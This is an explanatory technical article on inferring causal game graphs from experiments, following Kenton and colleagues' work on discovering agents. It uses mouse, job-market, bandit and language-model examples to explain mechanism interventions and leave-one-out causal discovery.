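# Inferring causal game graphs from experiments and identifying agents' decisions

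## Decisions, objectives and mechanisms: what the graph contains

A causal game graph is a diagram of a system in which one or more agents act. As in any causal diagram, the nodes are variables and the arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Each node is also labelled as a decision (an agent's choice), a utility (an objective those choices serve) or a chance node (any other variable). Colours show which agent each decision and objective belongs to. Researchers use these graphs to work out what an agent has an incentive to do, for instance whether a content recommender would gain from shifting its users' opinions.

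The modeller usually judges which variables in the graph to label as decisions and which as objectives. This is straightforward for a firm that sets a price, but harder for a machine-learning system with several interacting parts, none of which is obviously the one that chooses. A wrong label can make a system look indifferent to something it is steering. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed inferring the labels from experiments. The experimenter changes how actions lead to outcomes, gives the system a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether its behaviour shifts. Describing such an experiment exactly requires terms from causal modelling and game theory.

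### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, where each variable V has an equation of the form V = f(direct causes of V, noise of V) and the noise terms are independent. The equations are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the noise. The model's causal graph has an arrow from W to V wherever the equation for V depends on W.

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* has a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. Its final position is X. A piece of cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. U equals 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The causal graph is D → X → U. The cheese's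 location is part of the noise in U rather than a separate node, so the equation for U gives a mouse on the right the cheese with probability q and a mouse on the left the cheese with probability 1 − q.

An intervention replaces an equation. A hard intervention, written do(Y = y), replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that Y equals y. Suppose a mouse always chooses right and ends up on the right with probability 0.75. Someone who sees it find the cheese should raise that probability to about 0.96, because mice on the right find cheese far more often than mice on the left. But if the experimenter hands the mouse some cheese, which is do(U = 1), the probability stays at 0.75, because having the cheese then carries no information about where the mouse is.

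A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with a different one, which need not be a constant. One example is gritting the ice so that the mouse lands where it meant to 95% of the time. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) also let the intervention change the variable's direct causes. An interventional distribution is the probability distribution of the variables after someone has set some of them from outside, written P(V | do(Y = y)), where V is all the variables. The inference method takes a collection of these distributions as input.

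### Games, decision rules and expected utility

A causal game is a structural causal model in which chance and utility variables have equations but decision variables do not. The agent instead supplies a decision rule for each of its decisions, which is a possibly random map from what it observes to what it does. An agent's decision rules make up its policy. In the game graph, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for chance variables. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it chooses.

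Once every decision has a rule, the game is an ordinary structural causal model and one can compute probabilities from it. An agent's expected utility under a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ u · P^π(u),

where u runs over the possible totals of the agent's utility variables and P^π is the distribution that results from π. (When there are several agents, π has to include everyone's policy.) With a single agent, solving the game means finding the decision rule with the highest expected utility. With several, the best rule for one agent can depend on the rules of the others, and game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone.

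The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its decision rule is a single number, the probability r of choosing right. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The same holds for choosing left, with the sides swapped.

EU(right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

EU(left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

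Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives p(2q − 1) − (1 − p)(2q − 1), and so

EU(right) − EU(left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A mouse with rule r has expected utility 0.30 + 0.40r, which is largest at r = 1, so the mouse should always choose right.

The formula also holds when p is below one half, meaning the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side opposite to where it aimed. The mouse then does best to aim away from the cheese. If p or q is exactly one half, the gap is zero and the mouse has no reason to prefer either side.

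| p (lands where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | EU(right) | EU(left) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Hammond and colleagues use a job market as an example of a game between two agents who have different information. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The worker knows their own temperament, so an arrow runs from temperament to the worker's decision. The hiring system receives only the worker's education, so an arrow runs from the worker's decision to the hiring decision. No arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision, because the firm doesn't know the worker's temperament.

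### Mechanism variables

The graph D → X → U does not show that the mouse would choose left if the cheese usually lay on the left. The four rows of the table are different games with the same graph. Showing how the mouse's decision depends on where the cheese usually lies requires extra nodes for the parameters and the decision rule.

D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one run of the system, here one trip by the mouse. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which fixes how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. X̃ holds the value of p, Ũ holds the value of q, and D̃ holds the mouse's decision rule. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language summary of the work, calls these three the iciness, the cheese distribution and the policy.

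A mechanised causal graph shows the object-level variables and their mechanisms together. The mouse's graph has six nodes and seven arrows. D → X and X → U appear as before, and each of the three mechanisms has an arrow to the variable it governs. The other two arrows, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, run between mechanisms. They show what the game graph leaves out, which is that the mouse's decision rule may change if p or q changes and the mouse has had enough trips to learn of it. The arrow from Ũ is also labelled "terminal" to show that the mouse values the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means.

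These arrows run from the mechanisms for the mouse's position and cheese to its decision rule, although the mouse reaches both only after it has chosen. No effect precedes its cause, because p and q are lasting features of the ice and the cheese, and the mouse settles on a rule based on them before any particular trip. Arrows between mechanisms can also form loops. In the job market, the worker's best rule depends on how the firm hires, and the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanisms but not among object-level variables.

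### Why an agent's decision rule is not an independent mechanism

Ordinary causal models deliberately leave out arrows between mechanisms. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues give the reason as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes a causal process as made up of autonomous modules, where the conditional distribution of each variable given its causes does not "inform or influence" the others. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) separates influence from information. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one mechanism provides no knowledge of another. The variables themselves can still depend on each other, as when the mouse's position depends heavily on its choice. The principle only excludes links between mechanisms, such as one between the iciness and the cheese distribution.

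The standard example is air temperature and altitude. Countries differ in altitude, but the physical law relating temperature to altitude is the same in all of them, so a researcher can learn it from one country's data and use it in another. Predictions about interventions depend on the same stability. The modeller replaces one equation and keeps the rest, which gives the right answer only if the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged.

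When the system includes a mouse, changing one mechanism can change another. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that q drops from 0.9 to 0.1. A modeller who replaces the equation for U but keeps the rule "always choose right" will predict that the mouse finds cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that has learned of the move chooses left and finds it with probability 0.70. The prediction of 0.30 would be correct only if the mouse had no chance to learn of the move. The condition on information also fails, because an observer who knows that p is 0.75 and sees the mouse's rule switch from right to left can infer that q is now below one half.

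In the hiring system, a shift in the distribution of workers' temperament also changes the hiring rule, even though temperament is a chance variable that no agent controls. In Hammond and colleagues' numbers, the firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. Suppose education carries no information about temperament, and let h be the probability that a worker is hard-working. Hiring is then worth 3h − 2(1 − h) = 5h − 2 to the firm and rejecting is worth −h, so the firm should hire everyone if h is above one third and nobody if it is below.

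Hammond and colleagues conclude that game-theoretic models break the independence assumption. Kenton and colleagues specify that it fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that affects which rule is best for the agent. They think such failures are likely in sociological data and in data from reinforcement-learning agents (systems that learn from rewards) during training. This restricts much of causal machine learning, which relies on the assumption. Kenton and colleagues hope their method can find the arrows that violate it, so that others can apply the assumption only to systems that satisfy it.

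### Agents as systems that would adapt

The same failure of independence makes an agent detectable. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that has found the most profitable price, however, would set a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. Watching the rock and the firm under present conditions does not distinguish them, since both are already optimal. One has to change the conditions, or at least know what would happen if they changed.

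Whether an artefact counts as an agent under this definition can depend on whether the process that created it is included. If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the thermostat already on the wall keeps switching exactly as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. Similarly, reinforcement learning would have produced a different policy in a different training environment, but a trained policy, once frozen, generally does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight because, they argue, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

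*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the definition to propose a notion of "functional agency" that comes in degrees. Besides adapting, a system must generate actions towards an objective and represent how actions relate to outcomes. Thermostats fail this test too. Large language models pass in part, because they adjust to what is in their context without any change to their parameters. This complicates the point about frozen policies, since a model with frozen parameters may still act differently once someone tells it that the world has changed. If the modeller counts that message among the things observed at the decision, the model is applying its old decision rule to a new observation; otherwise, it has a new decision rule.

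### Where the method comes from

Game graphs descend from influence diagrams, which add decision and utility nodes to a graph of random variables to model a single agent's choices. Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended these diagrams to several agents, so that a game could be represented by its variables instead of a tree of possible moves. They also defined one decision as strategically relevant to another if the decision rule chosen at the first can affect which rule is best at the second. The arrows between non-decision variables in their diagrams need not represent causation.

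Mechanism variables have a separate origin in statistics. In 2002 A. P. Dawid drew causal diagrams in which each variable has an extra parent holding the parameters of its distribution. He acknowledged that these parameter nodes could be linked but did not study the links. His later survey, *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), cautions against reading a meaning into arrows just because they are drawn. In a mechanised causal graph, an arrow from one mechanism to another means that some experimental change to the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second.

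Hammond and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They gave Koller and Milch's diagrams a causal reading, added a mechanism variable for every node, and drew arrows into the decision rules. Their paper came out in 2023, but Kenton and colleagues drew on it in 2022, when it was still forthcoming. Hammond and colleagues start from a game whose decisions and utilities are already labelled, and infer which mechanisms each decision rule depends on from assumptions about how agents choose. Kenton and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from interventional distributions over unlabelled variables and recovering first the arrows and then the labels.

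## Designing experiments that can reveal a decision

An experimenter who sets variables on single runs of a system can learn which variables cause which, but not which of them are decisions, even with more runs and better measurements. This is because once every decision in a game has a rule, nothing in the resulting causal model shows which equations came from an agent.

### Why changes to single runs are not enough

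Experiments that only set D or X cannot distinguish a mouse that has learned to go right every time from a clockwork mouse whose steering has jammed at "right". Both slip on the ice equally often, so they find the cheese equally often. If the experimenter pushes either one to the left at the start, which is do(D = left), it gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If the experimenter sets either one down in the left-hand square, which is do(X = left), the probability is 0.10.

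The same argument works for any game. Fix a policy π. Kenton and colleagues write the result as M(π), a structural causal model that keeps the game's equations for chance and utility variables and adds one equation for each decision:

D = π(what the agent observes at D, noise of D).

A second system could have exactly these equations even though nobody in it chooses anything and the equation for D just describes how the device works. An object-level intervention do(Y = y) changes both systems in the same way, so P(V | do(Y = y)) is the same in both for every Y and y. A procedure that receives only these distributions must return the same labels for both systems, so it mislabels at least one.

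Letting the mouse see the cheese does not reveal whether it is making a decision, because a clockwork mouse with a light sensor and the same table of responses would produce the same distributions as a live mouse that follows the cheese. Single-run experiments also do not identify the mouse's objective, since a mouse that cared only about being in the right-hand square would go right every time too.

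### What a mechanism intervention requires

The argument assumes that the decision rule stays the same throughout the experiment. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter has to change the world in a way that gives the rule time to change. Kenton and colleagues do this by repeatedly placing the mouse in the squares and letting it adapt only on the basis of earlier trips. A mechanism intervention on the cheese changes where the cheese tends to be on every trip. The experimenter waits until the mouse has learned of the change and its behaviour has settled, then counts how often it goes right over many further trips. Measuring the rule exactly would take infinitely many trips, but 400 are enough to estimate the probability of going right with a standard error of at most 0.025. An object-level intervention changes only a single trip after behaviour has settled, so the mouse cannot prepare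 for it.

An experiment can fail in several ways that make an agent look like a mere device. The change may leave the best choice where it was. Gritting the ice makes going right even more worthwhile for a mouse that already goes right, so its rule doesn't change. Or the change may make a different choice best, but by too little for the mouse to notice. Moving the cheese so that it is on the right 45% of the time makes left the better choice, but only by 0.05. The mouse would need about 800 trips in each direction before that difference was twice its standard error. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, about 11 trips in each direction are enough. People often don't need these trials because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the experimenter can describe the change to them in words.

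The rule is harder to read when the agent observes something before it acts, because the rule covers every possible observation, including those that never come up. If every worker in the job market goes to university, watching the firm does not show how it would treat an applicant without a degree. The experimenter can find out with an object-level intervention, by sending the firm a few applications without degrees after its hiring rule has settled.

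Hammond and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between interventions made before agents choose their policies, which agents can take into account, and interventions made afterward, which they cannot adapt to. In a mechanised graph, the earlier interventions act on mechanisms and the later ones act on object-level variables.

The same physical change can be made with or without the agent's knowledge. Suppose half the workers in the job market are hard-working. In one equilibrium, hard workers go to university half the time, lazy workers never go, and the firm hires every graduate and 80% of everyone else. Now a lottery starts deciding who goes to university. If the firm does not know, it continues to hire 80% of applicants without degrees. If it does know, it realises that a degree no longer indicates whether someone is hard-working, and since enough workers are hard-working to make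 hiring worthwhile, it hires all applicants. The lottery is the same in both cases, so the rise from 80% to 100% comes entirely from the firm adapting. A hiring system that used a fixed lookup table would still hire 80% of applicants without degrees in both cases.

### Deriving the graph from two rounds of a bandit

So far the experimenter has known in advance which variables are mechanisms. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues show how mechanisms emerge from a plain record of repeated events. Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. X1 and U1 are the arm and reward in the first round, and X2 and U2 are those in the second. The arm affects the reward in each round, so the graph has X1 → U1 and X2 → U2. Each variable also has a mechanism, and the mechanism for X2, written X̃2, is the program's rule for picking the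 second arm. The program chooses this rule based on the first arm and reward, which adds the arrows X1 → X̃2 and U1 → X̃2.

Suppose arm A pays out with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2. The program picks its first arm at random, then stays with an arm that paid and switches away from one that did not. Its second-round rule is "play A" if it tried A and won or tried B and lost, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Swapping the two payout probabilities in the first round lowers this to 0.2, but swapping them only in the second round leaves it at 0.8, because the program picks its arm before it receives that round's reward.

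Kenton and colleagues first marginalise X1 and U1, which means removing them from the graph while keeping the influence that ran through them. The path Ũ1 → U1 → X̃2 becomes the direct arrow Ũ1 → X̃2. In the example, this arrow represents the fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

They then merge X̃1 with X̃2 into a single node X̃, and Ũ1 with Ũ2 into Ũ. Observing X̃ means observing the rule in the second round, but intervening on a merged node means setting it in both rounds. The arrows that remain are

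X → U, X̃ → X, Ũ → U and Ũ → X̃.

The last of these is terminal, because U has no effects through which it could matter to the program. So X is a decision, U is its utility, and the game graph is X → U, as expected.

The rule for intervening on merged nodes requires the new payouts to be in place from the first round, so that the program learns from scratch under them. Changing the payouts after the program has settled is a different experiment and may give a different result, because a program that has stopped trying arm B will not discover that B has improved.

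Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, later used this derivation to answer an objection from Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors. Commenting on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Carey wrote that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but that a physical system does not come with such a division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division but replied that the appendix obtains it from the object-level variables of a repeated game.

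The reply seems right for a bandit. It helps less with a system that does not go through similar rounds, and even when there are rounds, someone has to decide where each one starts and ends.

### Which process the experimenter allows to adapt

The timing of the change also determines the result for the thermostat and the trained policy, which generally adapt only together with the process that made them. Even a change to every run can reveal a decision only if it comes before the process under study has fixed the rule.

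| System under study | When the experimenter makes the change | Does the rule adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on the wall | After installation | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | Before they design it, with their knowledge | Yes |
| Trained policy with frozen parameters | After training | Generally no |
| Reinforcement-learning training process | Before training | Yes |

The rows also differ greatly in how much work they take to test. Rewiring a heater takes an afternoon. Testing a training process requires training a new policy for every setting of the environment, and preferably several, because training is partly random. The experiment on the designers is in practice a thought experiment, since nobody will ask a company to redesign its thermostats for a world with backwards heaters. Kenton and colleagues intend the method for both thought experiments and real ones, and think automatic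 use is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

The spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so Everitt attributes it to a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He treats the ant the same way. He contrasts these with "proper agents", which adapt without anyone redesigning, retraining or re-evolving them. Humans qualify because they can adjust to a new environment within a lifetime. Everitt described his thoughts on this as half-developed, but the distinction matters to an experimenter because showing that a training process adapts does not show that the policy it produced will keep adapting after release.

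An experiment can also give a finer result than yes or no. *agency from a causal perspective* proposes measuring how robust a system is by looking at which changes in its environment it adapts to appropriately, and how easy it is to retarget by looking at which changes in its utility it adapts to.

### Language models that adapt in context

Current language models cast some doubt on Kenton and colleagues' 2022 claim that a frozen policy generally does not adapt. A model that sets prices for a shop may well lower them, with its weights unchanged, when told that customers have become more sensitive to price. Whether it then has a new decision rule depends on how the modeller treats the message.

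*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) writes the agent's policy as π_θ(a | o, c), the probability of action a given the observation o and the context c, where θ is the model's weights. The context can be treated as a further observation or as part of the decision rule. If it is an observation, the rule is the whole function from o and c to a, and a new message doesn't change it. If it is part of the rule, the rule is the function from o to a with c held fixed, and a new message produces a new rule.

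Usage in the field leans towards the second reading, though terminology does not settle where an arrow goes in the graph. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* uses "adapted policy" for an agent whose memory and skill library have changed but whose weights have not. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likens the prompt to "temporary programming". Miehling and colleagues count changing behaviour in response to context as one form of adaptation, alongside updating the relationship between states and actions and reasoning about how to update it.

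The bandit is a better example. Its program never changes either, since the same code turns past arms and rewards into the next choice. In their derivation, Kenton and colleagues treat the history as part of the mechanism, because it comes from earlier rounds and is already in place when the new round starts. If the history were instead treated as an observation and the code as a fixed rule, the bandit would adapt no more than a thermostat does. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the notes that a language-model agent keeps from earlier runs are part of its decision rule, and a message that arrives during a run is an observation.

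On this reading, a model's policy can change even if its weights are frozen. The 2022 claim still holds for a model that begins every run from the same context, because nothing from earlier runs can reach it. It fails for a model that keeps a memory between runs and uses it to respond to changed consequences. In an intermediate case, a human operator notices that customers have changed and rewrites the model's standing instructions. The model and the operator then adapt together, as the thermostat and its designers do.

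How to run the experiment depends on where the agent stores its adaptation. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares storing it in the context with storing it in the weights. An agent can use experience in its context on the next task without any training, but different experiences must share limited space there. Changes to the weights last without taking up context, but they take more resources, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Because context space is limited, settled behaviour may change again as older notes drop out. Measurement can also change it, since each run used to identify the decision rule may add to the agent's memory. With a software agent, the experimenter can easily avoid this by copying the memory once behaviour has settled, starting each measuring run from that copy and discarding whatever the run writes.

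A change in behaviour after a change in text is weak evidence that an agent is responding to consequences. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with the opening part of a model's reasoning about another decision, which had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of that reasoning was used, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had taken on the original prompt. The text clearly affected the choice, but the experiment changed the reasoning without changing the consequences of the actions.

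A better test would describe the new consequences without hinting at an action, and include announcements that should make no difference. Suppose a model plays the mouse and learns only that the ice now usually carries it to the opposite side. If it wants the cheese, it should start aiming away from the cheese. If it also learns that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, it has no reason to change. A model that only reacts to the mention of slipping would probably treat both cases alike. The test also needs actions that have consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a model can adjust its responses without any permission or interface to act externally. In such a system, there may be no action–outcome relation for the experimenter to alter.

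### Agents that see only some of the changes

In a system with several agents, some may learn of a change while others do not. The worker in the job market may have another offer that the firm does not know about, and the firm may have undisclosed new hiring quotas. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all agents see an intervention or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) removes this restriction.

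Mishra and colleagues build every intervention from four operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable and removing one. They prove that, whichever agents see which changes, one can arrange the operations in stages so that each agent's view of the game matches the game's actual state after one of the stages. Their construction applies the changes that the first agent sees, undoes them, applies those that the second agent sees, and so on. To predict behaviour, one goes through the stages in order, finds an equilibrium for the game at each stage, and fixes the decision rules of the agents who see nothing further. The order matters because setting a variable to one value and then to another leaves it at the second. The calculation is intractable in general, and they demonstrate it only on small teaching examples.

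In one of these, Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two years each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. The experimenter changes the game so that both go free if both cooperate, and tells only Alice. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob still sees only mutual defection. If Alice cooperates or defects with equal probability and Bob defects, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the experimenter only made one outcome better.

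An agent's decision rule responds directly to what the agent has learned about the mechanisms, so an experimenter has to check that the agent knows about a change. Alice would behave the same way if the experimenter had lied to her about the change and made none. Bob's unchanged behaviour doesn't show that he is a fixed device, because nobody told him about the change.

Selective disclosure can also be useful in itself, as another of Mishra and colleagues' examples shows. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

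| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower stays with left and the leader gets 1. (The main text of the paper gives 2 for the secret commitment, but the payoffs in its appendix give 1.) The leader's rule is the same in both cases, so the follower must switch because it knows the rule. Comparing the two cases therefore reveals that the follower's rule depends on the leader's.

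A visible change can also hide a dependence of this kind. Suppose everyone in the job market has to go to university and the firm knows it. The firm then has no reason to consider how workers would have chosen, and Mishra and colleagues show that the arrow from the worker's decision rule to the firm's disappears. An experimenter who made university compulsory before varying the worker's rule would see no response from the firm, even though the firm would respond if workers were free to choose. Mishra and colleagues also give a general condition under which setting one variable removes an arrow between mechanisms.

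## Recovering the edges by varying one variable at a time

Once an experimenter can change mechanisms and measure settled decision rules, they need to infer the graph's arrows from the measurements. Kenton and colleagues do this with leave-one-out causal discovery, which tests each possible arrow separately.

### The leave-one-out test

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter takes these steps:

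1. Set every variable other than W and V to some chosen value.
2. Set W to one value and record the distribution of V.
3. Set W to another value, keep everything else the same, and record the distribution of V again.
4. If the two distributions differ, draw W → V and go on to the next pair.
5. If they match, try other values of W and of the remaining variables. Leave the arrow out only if V's distribution never changes.

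The procedure treats object-level variables and mechanisms alike. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible arrows to test.

Step 5 is needed because an arrow may show up under some settings and not others. Suppose the experimenter uses only deterministic mechanisms. The mouse lands where it aimed, lands on the opposite side, always lands on the right or always lands on the left. The cheese is in the right-hand square, the left-hand square, both or neither. If the mouse goes right whenever its choice makes no difference, it settles on these rules:

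| | Cheese right | Cheese left | Cheese in both | No cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lands where it aimed** | right | left | right | right |
| **Lands opposite** | left | right | right | right |
| **Always lands right** | right | right | right | right |
| **Always lands left** | right | right | right | right |

The first two columns show the arrow X̃ → D̃, because changing how the mouse lands changes its rule. The other two columns don't show this effect, so an experimenter who kept cheese in both squares throughout would wrongly conclude that the ice makes no difference to the mouse's rule.

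Holding the other variables fixed also separates direct from indirect influence. In the job market, changing the share of hard-working people alters the firm's hiring rule, which may alter who goes to university. But workers know their own temperament, so if the hiring rule stays the same, the share of hard workers doesn't affect what is best for any of them. The test therefore gives an arrow from the temperament mechanism to the firm's rule but none to the workers' rule.

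### Why the test works even when mechanisms form loops

Kenton and colleagues prove the procedure correct in one line, by appeal to the definitions. Once the experimenter has set every variable except V, the only equation still in force is

V = f(w, y, noise of V),

where w is the value of W and y stands for the values of the rest. If the distribution of V changes with w, then f must depend on w, which is what the arrow W → V means.

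Loops do not interfere with the test, because V could only influence itself through equations that the experimenter has replaced. In the job market example, once the experimenter fixes the workers' rule, the firm still adapts to the workers but the workers no longer adapt to the firm. Only the firm's rule can still adapt, so the test avoids the problem of multiple equilibria.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes the same point about a linear loop. Fixing one variable removes its equation, so that variable's effect on the other is the same as if there were no loop. Passive observation can give a different answer. If A = 0.5B + noise and B = 0.5A + noise, with independent noise terms of equal variance, regressing B on A gives a slope of 0.8, while setting A from outside gives the correct value, 0.5.

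The one-line proof has a gap. An arrow is defined by the equation, but the test compares distributions, and an equation can depend on W even when the distribution does not. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse's position matters on every trip, because only one square has the cheese. But the probability of finding it is 0.5 in both squares, so the test finds no arrow X → U. The procedure solves this by also varying Ũ, since the test detects the arrow once the cheese is more likely to be on one side. This solution isn't available for arrows into D̃, because no further mechanism lies behind the decision rule. For those arrows, the proof works only if the agent's response changes the distribution of its rules, which holds if the agent always adopts the same rule under the same conditions.

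### Finding what an agent can observe

An agent may have information that it does not use. The firm that knows about the university lottery hires everyone, so changing one applicant's education has no effect on the decision. To find the arrow from education to the hiring decision, the experimenter has to replace the firm's rule with one that uses education, such as "hire graduates only", and then vary one applicant's education.

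Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For each observation, some rule makes the decision depend on it, so the test finds every information link. No rule makes the hiring decision depend on temperament, because the hiring system never receives it.

An experimenter can easily impose a rule on software by swapping one function for another, but doing this with a mouse is much harder. A practical substitute is to give the mouse a reason to use the information. If a lamp's colour indicates where the cheese is and the mouse learns to use the colour to find it, the mouse can see the colour. Failure to learn is weaker evidence that it can't, since the mouse may see the colour without having worked out what it means.

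### Graphs that the procedure rejects

The procedure next checks that the arrows form a valid mechanised graph. It stops with an error if any arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or if any object-level variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism.

An arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism means that an event in one run changed a lasting feature of the system, as in the bandit's graph before Kenton and colleagues simplify it. A language-model agent whose memory carries over between test runs would also fail the check. The experimenter then has to separate the runs properly or choose different variables.

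A variable has two mechanisms if a change meant for another variable also affects it directly. For example, if making the floor icier also made the cheese slide, X̃ would have arrows to both X and U. If a variable has no mechanism, the experimenter's supposed control over it usually does nothing.

The check as written is slightly too lenient. It counts each variable's mechanisms but doesn't confirm that different variables have different ones, so a single mechanism governing both X and U would pass. The method also excludes loops among the object-level variables, but the check doesn't test for them. An experimenter should check both conditions separately.

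### How many settings the mouse requires

Kenton and colleagues do not count the experiments, so the figures here are calculated from the number of values each variable can take. D, X and U have two values each. If the experimenter uses only deterministic mechanisms, D̃ has two values and X̃ and Ũ have four each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. Testing the arrows into a variable requires every combination of the other five, which is 256 divided by that variable's number of values.

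| Variable left free | Settings of the other five |
|---|---|
| D | 128 |
| X | 128 |
| U | 128 |
| D̃ | 128 |
| X̃ | 64 |
| Ũ | 64 |
| **Total** | **640** |

Most of this work goes into checking that the graph is valid. If the experimenter assumes that single runs do not affect mechanisms and that each mechanism governs only its own variable, 72 settings are enough, 40 for the object-level variables and 32 for the mechanisms.

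However, the total of 640 leaves out random mechanisms, including the ice on which the mouse slips a quarter of the time. Adding one random setting each for X̃ and Ũ raises the total to 960.

The number of possible mechanisms grows very quickly with the number of direct causes. A binary variable with k binary causes has 2^k input combinations, and a deterministic mechanism assigns one of two outputs to each, so there are 2^(2^k) mechanisms.

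| Binary direct causes | Deterministic mechanisms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion |

If the mouse's choice also affected U directly, that single extra arrow would raise the total from 640 to 2,368.

When a reader called Algon asked about the running time in a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton gave a much lower estimate. He said he had not considered it in detail but thought the running time grew with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the published procedure loops over every setting of the remaining variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially. The procedure can stop early when it finds an arrow, but 23 of the mouse's 30 pairs have none, so it has to go through every setting for each of those.

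### Cheaper procedures and what they assume

Kenton and colleagues suggest faster algorithms, an acyclic one for the object-level variables and a cyclic one for the mechanisms, but warn that greater speed usually requires stronger assumptions.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first published in 2005) proves that log₂N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough to recover any graph without loops on N variables, if the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once. Randomising one at a time can take N − 1 experiments. For 16 variables, the two figures are 5 and 15.

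The saving comes from testing many pairs at once. Randomising one variable of a pair shows whether it directly affects the other, and leaving both alone shows whether they have a direct link in either direction. Each pair needs one test of each kind, or a randomisation of each variable in turn. Two experiments are enough for the mouse's three object-level variables. When the experimenter randomises D, both X and U vary with it, but among trips that end in the same square, U does not vary with D, so D affects U only through X. When the experimenter randomises X, U varies with it and D does not. The graph is therefore D → X → U. Leave-one-out discovery needs 12 settings for the same three variables with the mechanisms held fixed, although each of the two randomised experiments covers several settings.

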